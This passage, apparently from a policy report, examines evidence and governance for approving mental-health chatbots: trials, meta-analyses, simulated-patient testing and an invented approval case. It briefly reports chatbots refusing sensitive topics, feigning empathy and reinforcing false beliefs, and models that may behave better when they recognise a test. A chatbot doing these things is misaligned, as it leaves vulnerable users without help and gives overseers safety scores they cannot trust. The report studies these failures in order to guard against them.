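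Therabot's estimated effects on other conditions were large but imprecise. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of scores), and by convention 0.8 is large. After four weeks, the effect was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for weight concerns. Because each group had so few people, the true effect could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 1.30 for anxiety, and between 0.26 and 1.37 for weight concerns.

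Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants when a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it had given medical advice. According to Crisis Now, a site that covers crisis care, Therabot keeps talking to a user in danger while an alert button lets them contact emergency services directly and a member of the care team calls or texts.

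How common the 13 corrections seem depends on whether they are counted per reply or per person. About 100 people sent some 26,000 messages, so if each message got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, or about one for every eight people given the chatbot. If 100,000 similar people used it for eight weeks, staff would have to deal with about 14,000 safety concerns at the trial's rate.

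The trial therefore tested a chatbot that staff monitored. A company that removed the staff would be selling something the trial had not tested, and a board should not accept the results as evidence for it. The researchers warn that generative AI without clinician oversight can become dangerous to someone in a crisis.

### What a waiting list leaves open

Comparing users with people on a waiting list removes one important source of error. People tend to seek help when they feel especially bad, and many then improve on their own. Without a comparison group, that improvement can be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. The lack of such a group is the main weakness of a study by Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which followed 305 adults using a chatbot built for mental health. Both lead authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The study was a pilot to see whether such a product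 was feasible in ordinary use. A board could learn from it how people use the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot made them better.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list cannot show which part of the experience helped. Therabot's users received daily prompts, a new activity and the attention of a research team, and they knew they were getting the treatment. People on a waiting list know they are not getting it, which may make them gloomier when they fill in the questionnaire. They may also put off looking for other help because their turn is coming. Heinz and colleagues tried to have similar contact with both groups, but they could not hide from participants which group they were in.

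About 27% of the participants were also receiving other treatment, but random assignment should spread those people fairly evenly between the groups. It is less clear whom the results apply to, because around 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and everyone had answered an advertisement for a study of an AI therapist. People who distrust software, or who find it difficult to type about their feelings, might do worse.

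*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial that gave 486 students at three American colleges either a wellness app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list. Flourish's users reported slightly more positive feelings, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benefit may have come from general engagement rather than the app's content. They also argue, reasonably, that Flourish was never meant as a treatment and that most of the students were well to begin with. A board could approve Flourish on this evidence only for modest claims about positive feelings, loneliness and belonging.

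Two of the authors are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The team registered its plan before the trial, which limits its freedom to choose flattering results afterwards, and researchers without a stake collected the data. A board could require both safeguards. It should also ask for proof that an ethics committee approved each trial, since McKee's count of AI conference papers suggests that approval can't be taken for granted.

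### Trials with harder comparisons

The FDA's advisers wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and several trials published in 2026 did. The largest, reported by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks.

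Kai's users improved about two points more than either of the other groups on a standard 21-point anxiety scale, and about two points more than the waiting list on the PHQ-9. Post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, an analysis of what appears to be the same trial, reports that among students who began with anxiety in the clinical range, 56.5% of those using the AI had left that range by the end, compared with 10.4% of those in group therapy.

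Kai's advantage on anxiety was 2.17 points over group therapy and 2.15 over the waiting list, so group therapy did no better for anxiety than waiting did. The result is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot could match a treatment that works, such as good individual therapy. Kai also had human help. A university press release on EurekAlert! (2026) describes a support team that works at all hours and receives an alert when the system detects acute distress.

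*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial comparing a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT, which may be the comparison that matters most to a board. For three weeks, 44 people had structured sessions with the app, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. Both chatbot groups had lower PHQ-9 scores than the group that used neither, with effects of 0.47 for the app and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The therapy app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

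These results only weakly support either product. A second depression questionnaire and the measures of anxiety and well-being showed no significant benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the chatbots. The trial excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment, and participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable models.

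A board should ask makers to compare their chatbot with a general-purpose model, because many people who don't use the chatbot will use a general-purpose model instead. A chatbot might justify approval by being safer, even if it is no more effective. ChatMind, for example, had a system that detected talk of suicide or self-harm and sent users to national helplines. To justify approval this way, its maker would need to show that the extra protection works, and a three-week trial of 44 people cannot show that.

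Instructions alone may change a model's effect on people. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a pilot with 60 Afghan women, compared ordinary GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic and sensitive to trauma, and a waiting list. It reports that anxiety and depression fell significantly among the women who used the instructed version, compared with the other groups. This is hard to reconcile with the Kuta trial, where ChatGPT did well without special instructions. Both trials are too small to settle the question, but a board should be wary of a maker who relies on trials of the base model or of another product that uses it.

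The longest of the recent trials found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises this trial of a maternal health chatbot, which involved 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half had access to the chatbot, and the others received a children's book each month. After a year, the groups' depression and anxiety scores were almost the same. The chatbot was for maternal health generally, so this is not a fair test of an AI therapist, but the trial shows that a board can ask for a year of follow-up and a comparison group that receives an alternative to the chatbot.

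Heavier users of the maternal health chatbot had higher anxiety scores. Anxious people may have consulted it more, or using it may have made people more anxious. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, not how much people used it.

### What the trials add up to

*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 20 randomised trials of generative AI for mental health. The average effect on depression was 0.21, about half the size of the effects in the Kuta trial, and it was not clearly different from zero under a stricter calculation. Anxiety did not improve significantly. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. The trials reported very little about safety, and few followed people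 for more than three months.

Other reviews report similar results for anxiety but somewhat better ones for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. It reports an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies, and almost none on anxiety across eight.

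Older kinds of chatbot may have better evidence of benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies in adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable benefit for depression in chatbots that choose their replies from a stored set. Chatbots that follow fixed rules had a smaller but statistically significant effect. The effect of generative chatbots could be large, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. A board can also read stored replies before approving a chatbot, so the maker of a generative chatbot should have to show what users gain in return for the added risk.

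### Experts who read the conversations

A chatbot can say harmful things even while users' depression scores fall, and a trial that relies on questionnaires may miss those statements. A board could therefore ask clinicians to read conversations. Patricia Arean included this kind of review in her proposal to the FDA's advisers, and researchers at Brown University have shown what it might find.

According to Brown University's *New study* (2025), the computer scientists who led the research worked with mental health practitioners for more than a year. They first observed seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. The counsellors talked about their own problems to versions of GPT, Claude and Llama that had instructions to use the same therapy. The team then simulated chats based on real human counselling conversations, and three licensed clinical psychologists looked for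 breaches of professional ethics in a selection of them. The team identified 15 risks and sorted them into five groups:

- **Ignoring context.** The models overlooked people's experiences and gave everyone the same kind of advice.
- **Poor collaboration.** They dominated the conversation and sometimes reinforced a user's false beliefs.
- **Deceptive empathy.** They used phrases such as "I understand" to create a false sense of connection.
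- **Unfair discrimination.** They showed gender, cultural or religious bias.
- **Poor crisis management.** They refused to discuss sensitive topics, failed to direct users to help, or responded indifferently to suicidal thoughts.

A chatbot can fail a suicidal person by giving bad advice or by refusing to talk. A board that penalized only harmful replies would encourage makers to have their chatbots end every difficult conversation, which could leave users alone when they most need help.

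Some people will dispute that "deceptive empathy" is a violation, because a user who knows the chatbot is software may find "I understand" comforting without believing it. Professional codes were written for human therapists, who can mean those words, so a board that applied the codes to software would have to decide which rules still make sense. Its ethicists and lay members could contribute as much to that decision as its clinicians.

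The Brown researchers set out to identify kinds of failure, but a board cannot learn from their study how often each one happens or whether human counsellors would have done better. Zainab Iftikhar, who led the study, accepts that human therapists are prone to the same failings but points out that professional boards can hold them to account.

Another study design can measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians judged 888 answers from four models to 222 medical questions. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. The questions covered physical health, and the physicians judged each answer separately, whereas a chatbot's effect on a depressed person may build up over weeks. A board could still use this method to compare products, provided the reviewers did not know which chatbot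 wrote each answer.

### Software that plays the patient

Expert review is slow, and asking suicidal people to test an unapproved chatbot would be wrong. Automated tests avoid both problems by having one language model play the person seeking help while another scores the conversation. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change.

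It works in four steps:

1. The researchers start with transcripts of 259 real counselling sessions between two people, which trained annotators have already labelled as high or low quality.
2. A language model reads a transcript and writes a profile of the client, covering the person's main emotions, beliefs, symptoms and the stories they tell about their life.
3. A simulated client based on that profile talks to the chatbot.
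4. A separate "judge" model scores the chatbot with a checklist that clinicians use for motivational interviewing. It counts behaviours such as asking questions, reflecting back what the client said and trying to persuade. It also rates qualities such as empathy and partnership.

In PAIR-SAFE, the judge also checks each reply during the conversation, before the simulated client sees it, and can send it back for revision. Conversations improved on several parts of the checklist when the judge intervened. This is partly to be expected because the same checklist guided the revisions and measured the result, but the researchers report that an expert evaluation supported the finding.

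To check the judge, a clinician on the research team scored 50 of the real counselling sessions with the same checklist. The researchers then measured how similarly the two sets of scores ranked the sessions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was lowest, at 0.21, for the share of the counsellor's reflections that went beyond repeating what the client had said. It was 0.49 for confronting the client and 0.71 for empathy, and the highest figure for any item was 0.83.

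The higher figures make the judge useful for sorting conversations so that experts can read the most worrying ones first, but they do not justify relying on its scores alone. The comparison used only one clinician, who was also an author, and conversations between humans. A judge can also rank conversations correctly while scoring all of them too generously, so if a board set a pass mark, a chatbot that should fail could pass. A high score for motivational interviewing also does not prove that a chatbot will recognise a suicidal user.

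Simulated clients have limits too, because they may not write like real people. When the researchers compared their simulated client's replies with what the real person had said next, the content matched 59% better than it did for randomly paired people, but the writing style matched less than 1% better. A chatbot that copes with articulate simulated clients may still miss danger in a real user's short, misspelt message.

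Makers could also train their chatbots to pass a published test without making them safer. To make this harder, a board could keep some of its simulated patients secret and replace them regularly. It would still have to allow for models that show signs of recognising tests, because if a chatbot behaves better when it recognises one, its score will overstate its safety. Transcripts from real users, shared with their consent, are a useful check on this.

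Automated tests are most useful when combined with other evidence. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to examine how well a chatbot delivered a structured treatment. A board could similarly run thousands of simulated conversations, have clinicians read a sample along with the worst cases, and permit a trial with real patients only if the chatbot did well. Because the tests are easy to repeat, the board could also run them again after an update.

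### Why trials miss rare harm

None of these methods directly measures how many users come to serious harm. In an August 2026 review described by SmarterArticles, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of language-model chatbots. They listed 22 types of harm, but concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as false statements, bias and excessive agreement with the user occur, and how they affect users.

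A board could demand a trial that counts harmful events. The Kuta trial reported no safety incidents or adverse events, but only 104 of its participants used one of the two chatbots, so it could have missed uncommon harms.

Suppose each user has the same probability *p* of serious harm. The probability that one user escapes harm is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* users escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

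(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial of 100 users has no serious events, the upper limit on the risk is about 3%. If the real risk were 3%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all 100 would be unharmed. The table shows how slowly the limit falls as trials grow, and how many people could be harmed if a million used the product.

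| Users with no serious event | Upper limit on the risk | Harm this allows per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (ChatMind's group in the Kuta trial) | about 7% | 68,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 336 (the size of Kai's group) | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower or even zero. But to rule out a risk above one in 10,000, a board would need about 30,000 users without a serious event, nearly 90 times as many as used the AI in the Kai trial.

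The calculation also assumes, generously, that researchers notice every serious event and that trial participants resemble later users. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, who may well be at greater risk. Their result covers only three weeks, while some people will use a chatbot for years. When staff step in to protect participants, as they did with Therabot, a clean record is evidence about the chatbot and the staff together.

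A larger trial would also have to separate harm that the chatbot caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose one person in 1,000 would normally come to serious harm during the trial, and the chatbot doubles that risk. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most chatbot companies could not organise a trial of 47,000 people, and it would expose half of them to an unapproved product.

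A board could reasonably accept weaker evidence about rare harm before release and require the rest afterwards. It might accept a trial of 1,000 users that rules out risks above 0.3%, and then limit how many people could use the chatbot until the maker had followed the first 30,000. This release would be more gradual than that of most software, and it would work only if the maker could reliably detect harm. Users who stop replying may have lost interest, but they may also have been harmed.

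How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on how much good the chatbot does. Doctors accept dangerous side effects from a drug that treats a deadly disease. An average improvement of 0.21 in depression, with no clear benefit for anxiety, justifies far less risk, although a board might accept more for people who cannot get any other help. The board could publish the upper limit on the risk of harm alongside its approval, so that users and clinicians can distinguish a chatbot that harmed nobody in a trial of 100 people from one that harmed nobody among 30,000.

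## How could a board approve a chatbot built for mental health?

A release board would have to decide whether to approve a chatbot before anyone could know how often it caused rare but serious harm. Its decision would therefore depend partly on who sat on the board, how they voted and what conditions they could impose. No existing body does quite this job, but ethics committees, companies' own safety committees and a new FDA pilot offer some useful precedents.

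### Who should run the board

The simplest arrangement is a board inside the company. Woebot, an older support chatbot that used material by trained writers, had such a committee. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes the committee in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. The members were the company's chief clinical officer, its vice president of regulatory affairs and an outside physician, whom the company paid to chair it. Other staff collected reports of possible harm and prepared cases for the committee. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events.

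People inside a company know the product and can act quickly when something goes wrong. But the outsider on Woebot's committee was outnumbered, and the clean record covers only harm that the company could detect through users' reports, surveys and reviews of flagged conversations. That record was also hard for outsiders to check. Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) tried their checklist on Woebot in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* and found no published figures for how accurately it recognised worrying messages. Darcy says the company did measure this in its research, so a board with legal powers could have demanded the results.

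Accredited private boards would be more independent and could meet often, but makers might seek out the most lenient one. A public authority could prevent this by assigning each application to a board at random and setting the fee. It would also need to check the boards' decisions.

A public body has the best claim to make binding decisions, and it loses no customers when it refuses a product. But it depends on the government for money and staff, as cuts at the federal office that oversees IRBs have shown. In the United States it might also need new legal powers. The FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI in August 2026, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the paper does not address whether the agency already has the authority to do what the paper suggests. Controls after release may need new legislation, and a board that also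 covered wellness chatbots would almost certainly need it, because those chatbots mostly fall outside device law.

The best arrangement is probably for a public body to decide whether to approve a chatbot and to pay accredited laboratories and clinicians to test it. Makers would pay the public body a fixed fee, whatever the result. They would keep their own safety committees for daily work, such as reading alerts, which can arrive at any hour.

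The board's members also need to be chosen carefully. A minister who chose every member could fill the board with political allies. Professional associations know who is competent, but therapists compete with chatbots for patients, so their associations have an interest in the outcome. An independent panel could choose members from open applications and appoint them for fixed terms.

### Who should sit on it, and how should they vote?

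A release board would need an ethicist, a lawyer, a clinician, a software safety expert and people who have used mental health services. US law does not require an IRB to include an ethicist or a lawyer. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, wants human mental health experts involved so that AI does not evaluate itself by its own standards. He also asks for advice from legal and ethics experts.

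There are arguments against requiring each of these seats. Ethicists have no licence or agreed qualification, and one might present a personal dislike of chatbots as a principle. A lawyer could advise the board without a vote. Many people who best understand language models work for the companies that make them. One former patient cannot speak for all patients and may hesitate to contradict four professionals, so the board should have at least two former patients, sharing one vote.

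Compulsory seats are worth the difficulty of filling them, because board members who call in experts only when they see a need may not know what they are missing. A lawyer, for example, may not realise that a base model's supplier can change it overnight, and a software engineer may not know how it feels to confide a suicidal thought and get a phone number in reply.

The voting rule matters as much as the membership. Suppose each of the five groups has one vote and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good chatbot, and their mistakes are independent. If every group had a veto, a good chatbot would pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the board would block about 41% of good chatbots. Under a simple majority, the board would block a good chatbot only if at least three groups wrongly objected, which would happen less than 1% of the time.

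But a majority can outvote the only member who understands a danger. A reasonable compromise is to require four votes out of five, which would block about 8% of good products under the same assumptions. A lone objector could not stop a release but could delay the vote once, send the maker a written question and publish a dissent. Real members influence one another, so these percentages only illustrate how a veto for every discipline could block many good products.

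### Deadlines, appeals and published reasons

A legal deadline would protect makers from a board that never decides. The board could have 60 days, the limit the UK long set for ethics opinions on most clinical trials, not counting time the maker spends answering questions. It is less clear what should happen if the board is late. Automatic approval would let products through because the board was short of staff, while automatic refusal would punish makers for the board's failure. Refunding the fee and reporting the delay to the legislature would put pressure on the board without deciding the case by default.

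Makers should be able to appeal to a different panel, but only over errors of fact, law or procedure. Otherwise a rich company could keep appealing until it found a friendlier panel. Patient groups and clinicians should also be able to appeal against approvals, because the people an approval might harm have usually not heard of the product yet.

The board should publish its reasons, including any dissent. Professional bodies have already asked the FDA for similar disclosures. *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) reports that the American Psychological Association wants a public list of cleared products and those the FDA has chosen not to regulate actively. The American Psychiatric Association wants standard labels that identify the model, its validation studies and its limitations.

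Publishing a refusal could ruin a small company over a fault it could fix in a month. But if refusals stayed secret, nobody could tell whether the board was too strict, and other countries might approve the same product without knowing about the fault. The board could publish each refusal once the deadline for an appeal had passed, without revealing users' conversations or its secret test cases.

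### What could replace consent, the protocol and the end date?

When a chatbot moves from a study to a public release, its users lose several protections. A release board would need substitutes for them.

| | Research study | Ordinary release | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A limited group that meets entry criteria | Anyone who signs up | A user limit and checks at sign-up |
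| Their permission | Informed consent | Terms of use | A short notice, a check that users understand it and an easy way out |
| What stays fixed | The protocol | Nothing, unless the maker chooses | A named version, limits on its use and minimum standards of performance |
| When it ends | A date or number of participants | No set end | An expiry date, with renewal only on new evidence |
| What others learn | Study results | Whatever the maker publishes | A duty to report outcomes and harm |

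Terms of use are a poor substitute for consent because they mainly set out a legal relationship, and most people accept them without reading them. A consent form should explain what is still unknown about the treatment and let people ask questions or leave. A chatbot could give a similar explanation in a few sentences, check the user's understanding with two or three questions, such as whether a human reads the messages, and repeat the main points later. Woebot did some of this by often reminding users that it was a robot, was not a crisis service and had no human reading along. It also let users delete their data by asking.

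The FDA is trying a form of limited release that raises the same problem. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, makers of certain unauthorised devices can offer them to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme while collecting evidence. The FDA may agree not to enforce several usual requirements, possibly including those on informed consent and IRB review. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that patients must still give "enhanced consent" after being told that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive specific data about it. This is better than a page of terms, but it doesn't necessarily tell patients everything a research consent form would.

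Even with a good notice, someone who is desperate may agree to anything, and nobody is there to see it. A release board cannot rely on users' consent as much as an IRB can, so it should accept less risk for the same chatbot.

A board can't review a chatbot's replies in advance, as it can the questionnaires in a study protocol, because no document can specify what a language model will say. The board could instead approve limits: who may use the product, what it may do, when it must hand over to a human and how well it must perform in tests. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based approach", inspired by how clinicians gain their credentials, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*.

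The comparison with clinicians is helpful up to a point. A therapist's licence depends on training, examinations and later conduct, and nobody approves the therapist's sentences in advance. But a language model that handles one suicidal patient sensibly may behave bizarrely with the next because of an odd turn of phrase. Examiners can assume that a therapist will not do this, so a chatbot would need many more tests.

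A chatbot's approval would end on an expiry date rather than at the end of a study, and the maker would have to show that approval should continue. However, an abrupt shutdown could hurt people who had come to rely on the chatbot. If approval expires, the maker should stop taking new users at once but give existing users a couple of months to finish and find other help.

### An invented example

Larkstep is a fictional chatbot, and all figures about it are invented. It teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to adults with mild depression, meaning a score of 5 to 9 on the PHQ-9. In a ten-week course, users plan enjoyable activities and test their gloomier predictions against what happens. Its developer has fifteen employees and runs Larkstep on another company's base model.

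Its file could follow UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which tells researchers what to include when they ask an IRB to approve a study of an AI tool. Larkstep's maker submits:

- **Intended use.** A plain statement of who the product is for and what it does, with copies of the planned advertisements.
- **The system.** The version of the base model, the instructions Larkstep adds to it, and who can change either.
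- **Evidence of benefit.** A 12-week trial that randomly assigned 900 adults to Larkstep, a general-purpose chatbot or a waiting list. Larkstep's effect on depression was 0.25 compared with the waiting list, with no clear difference from the general-purpose chatbot.
- **Evidence on safety.** No serious harm among the 300 Larkstep users, which puts the upper limit on the risk at about 1%. In simulated conversations with veiled references to suicide, Larkstep missed 4% and the general-purpose chatbot missed 11%.
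- **Crisis plan.** What happens when the software detects danger, and who is on duty.
- **Privacy.** What the base model's supplier receives, how long it keeps the data and whether it can train on them.
- **Known failures and stopping rules.** Where the chatbot performs badly, and what results would make the company suspend it.
- **User notice.** The text that replaces a consent form, with evidence that people understand it.

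This is a lot for a small company to produce, but it is realistic. Limbic, a British company, submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies, to join the FDA pilot, according to its chief executive in Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Its product, Unpacked, delivers CBT in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice, and a clinician is responsible for each patient.

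Unpacked also shows what evidence a maker can assemble. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a study in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or the same model inside Limbic's safety software. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the transcripts for competence in CBT. The models with Limbic's software averaged 4.5, higher than both the models alone, which averaged 3.2, and the human therapists. But the volunteers did not report being at risk of harming themselves, and one competent session does not prove that patients get better, so Larkstep's board would want its trial as well.

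Each of the five groups on the board finds something to object to in Larkstep's file.

| Member | Objection | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Mild depression can become severe during a ten-week course. | Repeat the PHQ-9 every two weeks and offer a human assessment to anyone who scores 10 or more. |
| Ethicist | Rewards for daily use may encourage lonely people to depend on the app. | Remove the rewards and encourage users to finish the course. |
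| Lawyer | The notice promises to delete conversations, but the supplier may keep copies. | Get a contract that requires deletion, or change the promise. |
| Software safety expert | Real cries for help may be harder to recognise than simulated ones. | Test the detector on real messages that users have agreed to share. |
| People who have used services | The chatbot gives a helpline number and ends the conversation. | Keep the conversation going until a person takes over. |

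The software expert's worry is realistic. In the tests that Innolitics summarises, Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and risk to others had an F1 score of 0.69 out of 1. F1 combines the share of dangerous messages that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss 31% of dangerous messages. Limbic has other safeguards, including clinicians who review sessions, and Larkstep would need some too.

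After the maker agrees to these changes, the board approves Larkstep by four votes to one. The ethicist dissents because the trial did not show that Larkstep works better than a general-purpose chatbot, and official approval might suggest that it does. The majority replies that Larkstep is better at noticing danger and that refusing it would leave people with the general-purpose chatbot. The board sets these conditions:

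- **User limit.** Larkstep may admit 3,000 people in its first six months, and up to 30,000 if the board accepts the results.
- **Excluded groups.** It may not admit anyone under 18 or people with current suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania, dementia or an eating disorder. The sign-up page must direct them to a suitable service.
- **Crisis handover.** A trained person must take over within five minutes, day or night. If the company cannot staff the service, it must stop admitting users.
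- **Reporting.** The company must report serious harm within 24 hours and send a summary every month. It must also contact a random sample of people who stop using the app.
- **Honest claims.** Advertisements must not suggest that Larkstep is more effective than a general-purpose chatbot.
- **Expiry.** The approval lasts 12 months and covers only the version in the file. (How the company could update it is the subject of the next section.)

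The exclusions resemble those in the FDA pilot. Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind, the pilot's other mental health company, excludes people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Such exclusions make a product safer partly by turning away the people who most need help. They also depend on honest answers, so Larkstep has to keep checking after sign-up.

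The user limit also keeps the crisis service manageable. If safety concerns arose as often as in the Therabot trial, 3,000 users would need about eight interventions a day and 30,000 would need about 76. Larkstep's users would probably be less ill than Therabot's, but the company would still need to hire many more people before the second stage.

### What delay costs

Some people who would have used Larkstep during the review have no other care. Suppose the review takes three months, 6,000 people would have started using Larkstep in that time, and it would have helped one in 20 of them recover. The delay would then prevent 300 recoveries. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that Larkstep has a fault that would seriously harm one user in 1,000, and that the review would find it. The fault would harm six people over the three months, so the review would prevent 1.5 serious harms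 on average in that time. Many people would reasonably prefer the 300 recoveries to preventing those harms.

But an undiscovered fault keeps causing harm after the three months. If nobody found it for two years, 48,000 people would have used the product and 48 would have come to serious harm. Since there is a one in four chance that the fault exists, the review prevents 12 serious harms on average, with the same 300 recoveries delayed or lost. The case for review is therefore strongest when faults are likely and hard to spot after release. A long review does much less good if users would notice the problem within a week.

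Delay also does less harm if the chatbots people use instead work about as well, as Kuta and colleagues' small trial suggests they might, and more harm if the product awaiting approval is much safer. A board should therefore move fastest when a chatbot clearly handles crises better than what people already use.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a broader version of the objection in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warning the FDA that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to comply, but it conceded that rules could be badly calibrated "in either direction".

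Waiting until a product is popular before reviewing it also makes it politically harder to control. The law professor Hank Greely, writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that early on nobody knows enough about a technology's harm to justify controlling it, and by the time they do, control has become slow and expensive. He concludes that risky new technologies should be proven safe and effective before people use them outside research. This is a good reason to review new purpose-built chatbots early, but it is too late to do the same for the general-purpose models that millions already use.

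### Would a board be too cautious?

If a board approves a dangerous chatbot and a user dies, newspapers may report the death. But nobody complains when the board refuses a good one, because the people the chatbot would have helped never find out. Members who want to protect their reputations will therefore tend to refuse or ask for another study.

Deadlines and appeals would help, as would requiring the board to estimate the harm of refusing a product. With each refusal, the board could state how many people would probably have used the product and what other care they could get. If another country approved a product the board had refused, the board could follow the results there and publish them. Members who have used mental health services may also remember what it was like to wait for treatment.

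Boards also face pressure to be lenient. Greely describes FDA regulation as under constant assault from producers, physicians, disease organisations and patients who want faster and easier access. A release board might become too lenient if it heard most persistently from lobbyists. Publishing the estimated harm of both approval and refusal would make bias in either direction easier to see.

### Could small makers afford it?

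Darcy defends strong safety governance, which makes her criticism of it more credible. Woebot's committee relied on a large staff, including a statistician and a doctoral-level head of safety monitoring. She warns that when doing the right thing is too slow and expensive, people may feel encouraged to act as if they were unregulated. A chatbot company can easily do this by calling its product a wellness app.

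A lower application fee for small companies would help only a little, because trials and round-the-clock staff cost far more. The board could save them more by paying for shared tests, including a library of simulated patients, and by exempting low-risk products. Daniel Barron, also writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that regulators should judge an AI tool by its specific task, and that an appointment-scheduling assistant may need no formal regulation.

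Approval is also worth little to a company that cannot then make money from its product. In 2017, Pear Therapeutics became the first company to get FDA clearance for a digital therapeutic, an app that doctors prescribe to treat a disease. It announced its bankruptcy in 2023 after struggling to find a sustainable way to get paid for its apps, which cost more than $1,000 each, according to Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026). If a government requires expensive evidence, few small companies are likely to produce it unless insurers or public health services will pay for approved products.

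Staged release is the best answer to all three objections, because some people get the product early, the board risks less with each decision and the maker can earn money while it gathers evidence. The FDA pilot works roughly this way. The FDA expects to admit about ten makers in each of four areas, including depression and anxiety, and to require regular reports, perhaps every six months. Makers must eventually apply for full authorisation, but Medicare can pay for the care in the meantime.

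The pilot is too new to have shown whether this works, and it differs from Larkstep's release in two important ways. It admits only devices for use under a clinician's supervision, which a company like Larkstep's might struggle to provide. The FDA's description also includes a limit on the number of makers but none on the number of patients, although a popular product could reach a great many.

If the number of users is limited, someone must decide who gets the 3,000 places. If Larkstep admitted the first people to apply, it would favour those who follow technology news. A lottery would be fairer, and comparing applicants who got places with those who didn't would give the board better evidence than it could get from users alone. That comparison would make the lottery a randomised experiment designed to gain general knowledge, so an ethics committee might have to approve it first.

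## What happens to the approval when the chatbot changes?

Larkstep's approval covers one version of the invented chatbot for 12 months, but few real chatbots stay the same for that long. A research ethics committee approves each amendment to a study before it takes effect, which works because researchers control their own protocols. But a chatbot's maker may not control the base model its product runs on, or know when that model has changed.

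### How research studies change

Michigan State University applies the rule on amendments to every change in non-exempt research, "no matter how minor", so a team needs permission before rewording even one question on a questionnaire. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), minor changes can get the same expedited review as some minimal-risk studies.

If a trial's chatbot started telling participants to stop taking their medication, the exception for immediate hazards would let the team switch it off at once. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to Eliminate an Apparent Immediate Hazard to Subjects* gives researchers five business days to report such a change in a study of an investigational device, and 14 in other studies. They must also submit it as a formal protocol change.

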